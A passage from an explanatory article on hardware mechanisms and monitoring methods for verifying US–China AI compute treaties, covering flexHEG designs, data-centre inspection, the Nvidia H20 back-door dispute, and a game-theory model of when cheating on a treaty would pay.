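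Engineers from the rival states could design this hardware together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear inspections. They could also publish the design and pay outsiders to find flaws. Either approach takes time. Work on the inspection equipment for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles began years before the two sides signed it.

States that can't work together could build duplicate parts. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each bloc make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one processor couldn't produce a false record unless the other processor produced the same one. The blocs could also put one sealed enclosure inside another, each from a different maker. The cost of security might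 rise from 5% to 10%, which they think buyers could bear.

Duplicate processors protect against false records better than against sabotage. One bloc could shut down its rival's data centre by making its own processor give a wrong answer, which would lock the device.

Both blocs would also have to watch the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, a representative of each bloc on site, and machines that will make only the agreed design. The overseers would send randomly chosen chips to testing laboratories and thoroughly test about one in 1,000 finished devices. If an attacker altered 1,000 devices, this sample would have about a 63% chance of including at least one altered device.

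The overseers would also assign the finished devices to customers at random. If an attacker altered only a few devices, the sampling would probably miss them, but the attacker couldn't choose which data centre received them.

### From one chip to a whole building

Harack and colleagues compare security boundaries of several sizes, since a larger one needs fewer seals but contains more equipment.

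| What the boundary encloses | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One AI chip | Very detailed control | Every chip needs its own enclosure |
| A pod of dozens to hundreds of chips | Matches the group of chips that works on one task | An inspector may have to watch every repair |
| A data centre in a shipping container | An army can keep its location secret | Repairs may require a trip back to the inspectors |
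| A whole data centre | Inspectors already know how to check buildings | Someone could hide a tiny transmitter inside |

The container is the most speculative proposal. Its sensors would keep reporting to the inspector, but these reports could reveal the container's location. For example, a rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse and note when the sensors registered it. The owner could shield the container and use less precise sensors, though neither defence would be perfect.

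Each government will want to test the equipment thoroughly before installation. If they take turns testing it in their own laboratories, whoever has it last could alter it. Harack and colleagues propose a shared facility where both teams test it at the same time.

They also describe how two data centres could work together to check AI training.

1. Both governments inspect the host's data centre and a second one in neutral territory.
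2. While the host trains a model, its equipment sends the inspector cryptographic fingerprints of the data, code and results. The fingerprints reveal nothing about the contents but commit the host to them.
3. The host later sends the encrypted records to the neutral data centre, which checks them against the fingerprints.
4. The inspector's secret tests run on the records there. Both governments see the results, and the neutral data centre deletes everything else.

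The host doesn't learn the tests, and the inspector doesn't learn how the model works. No existing system can do all this, but Harack and colleagues think governments could verify that data centres follow rules within a few years, with a serious effort. A host could still smuggle information out in the last digits of numbers, where it would look like random noise. The scheme also depends on confidential computing, so inspectors would have to prevent the physical attacks that broke several trusted execution environments in 2025.

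### Monitoring from outside the AI chip

Some checks could work even if the AI chips were insecure. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips. Software then tests whether the traffic fits the job the host declared. Engineers could add some taps to existing data centres, but the strongest versions would need new hardware next to the chips. Researchers have yet to show that they can detect a second job hidden in the traffic.

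Analogue sensors measure physical quantities such as power use. Suppose a cluster uses 7,200 megawatt-hours in a month. The inspectors rerun samples of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust, and estimate that all the declared work needed 6,000 megawatt-hours. The other 1,200 megawatt-hours might have powered a secret training run. But if the estimate could be 20% too low, the declared work might account for all the power. Baker and colleagues list making such estimates more accurate among the unsolved problems.

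A power meter can also be used to spy. Harack and colleagues note that measuring a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal some of the data it is processing. Power totals over longer periods are much safer to share and may be enough for an inspector who only wants to know how much computing took place.

Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions in their accounts. Interviews need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against people who have prepared to lie. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could abuse them.

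A combination of methods is harder to defeat than a single one. If taps, sensors and interviews each had a 60% chance of exposing a secret training run, and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed about 94% of the time. In practice the chances would be less independent, because a government that controlled the building, the power supply and the staff could work against all three at once. Baker and colleagues expect that states will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

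### China's questions about Nvidia's chips

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed to American proposals for tracking exported chips and to claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence of a back door.

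Nvidia denied the allegation. In a blog post the following month, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, it argued that deliberate weaknesses would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read private messages. Nvidia's denial may well be true, but Chinese engineers could not confirm it from the company's closed designs.

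The dispute began two months after Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. Even if a chip only has to report its location, a Chinese buyer has to trust Nvidia's assurance that the chip contains no kill switch. A mechanism that one government requires and its own companies build is therefore a poor starting point for a treaty, even if it works well for export controls.

The United States and China have at least agreed to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Officials can warn each other of an incident without verified hardware, but engineers could hardly design a shared device until their governments had held talks of this kind.

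### Two kinds of treaty

Aarne and Petrie describe two main ways to build a treaty on flexHEG. In a verification-based treaty, the hardware reports what the chips do but doesn't stop them. A state can break the rules or refuse to report, and the others can then impose sanctions or drop their own limits.

In a ruleset-based treaty, the chips block forbidden work. For example, they might prevent the training of a model above a certain size until it had passed safety tests. No state could leave suddenly, because none could change the rules on its chips by itself. A state could start making chips without flexHEG, but the others would probably have time to react.

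The ruleset offers more protection than a verification-based treaty until somebody breaks it. If one state secretly found a flaw that freed all its own chips, its rivals' chips would still be bound by the rules, and the cheater could refuse to approve any change that would free them. Under a verification-based treaty, the other states could respond as soon as they detected the cheating. Aarne and Petrie therefore think such a treaty would probably be more stable, although its collapse could start a very fast race.

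### When would cheating pay?

Their argument for stability uses a simple model of two rivals. Keeping the treaty is worth 1 to each side, and winning an AI race is worth W. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe such as a major war or a loss of control over AI. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and q is the cheater's chance of winning if it doesn't, cheating fails to pay when

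W × (1 − p) × q < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, W = 1.5 and p = 10%, so a state would cheat only if q were above about 74%. Quick detection keeps q closer to 50%, because the other side can rejoin the race before falling far behind.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, a 56% chance of victory would be enough to make cheating worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between states that mainly want to keep what they have and states that always want more. They based the 10% partly on a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and raised the figure because a race without an agreement would be more dangerous.

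The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic and can make cheating look less attractive than it is. If losing were worth 0.4, for instance, the limit on q would fall from 74% to about 65%.

They also claim that if p is greater than 1/W, cheating is never worthwhile, whatever the chance of winning, but their own formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/W. For W = 4, the chance of catastrophe would have to exceed 75%, not 25%. The mistake doesn't affect the 74% figure, but it makes treaties look too stable when the prize is large.

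A state that is already ahead may not want to join. With an 80% chance of winning and W = 1.5, it would gain from a treaty only if it believed the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%. The weaker state could offer concessions to make the treaty more attractive. The model is more useful for showing which beliefs matter than for predicting what Washington or Beijing would do.

### Who controls the rules?

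Whoever writes the rules for hardware that can enforce a treaty can also use it to their own advantage. For example, a group of governments could slow down a rival's chips or block a kind of AI model that only one country uses.

Aarne and Petrie would require every major state or bloc in a small group to sign each change, so that no rival could impose a rule alone. Smaller states could share one signature. But because the rules would expire regularly, a single government could threaten to let everyone's chips lock unless it got its way.

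To prevent this, some of the signatories could extend the existing rules without the rest. The number needed is hard to choose. If one signature were enough, a government could agree to stricter rules and secretly keep the old ones running on some of its own chips. If an extension needed two of three signatories, any two could refuse to sign and make demands of the third.

Another safeguard would let small groups of chips run any calculation, even after the rules expired. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, but say this safeguard would be very hard to build into early versions. They would also keep enforcement hardware out of personal communication devices.

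Operating licences are the most direct form of control. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could keep a chip running, so that disabling it would require all of them to refuse. This would largely remove China's fear that the United States would shut down its chips, because China could license them itself. But China could also keep licensing chips used to break the treaty, and other states couldn't disable those chips by refusing their own licences.

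Aarne and Petrie reply to the wider objection by arguing that governments will control AI chips anyway if they come to think AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. FlexHEG could then make that control more private and give more countries a say in it. This is a reasonable defence of flexHEG in that situation, but a weak reason to install enforcement hardware before governments see AI that way.

A verification-only treaty avoids much of the problem, because owners know what they are reporting and can refuse. The host would still have to be sure that a later update couldn't turn the reporting device into an off switch. It could be more confident if the device had no physical means of stopping the chip. That can be true of a power meter or a tap that only copies traffic, but not of flexHEG's interlock, because all the chip's data passes through it. A suspicious host would probably accept a meter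 or tap before an interlock, even though the inspector would get weaker evidence.
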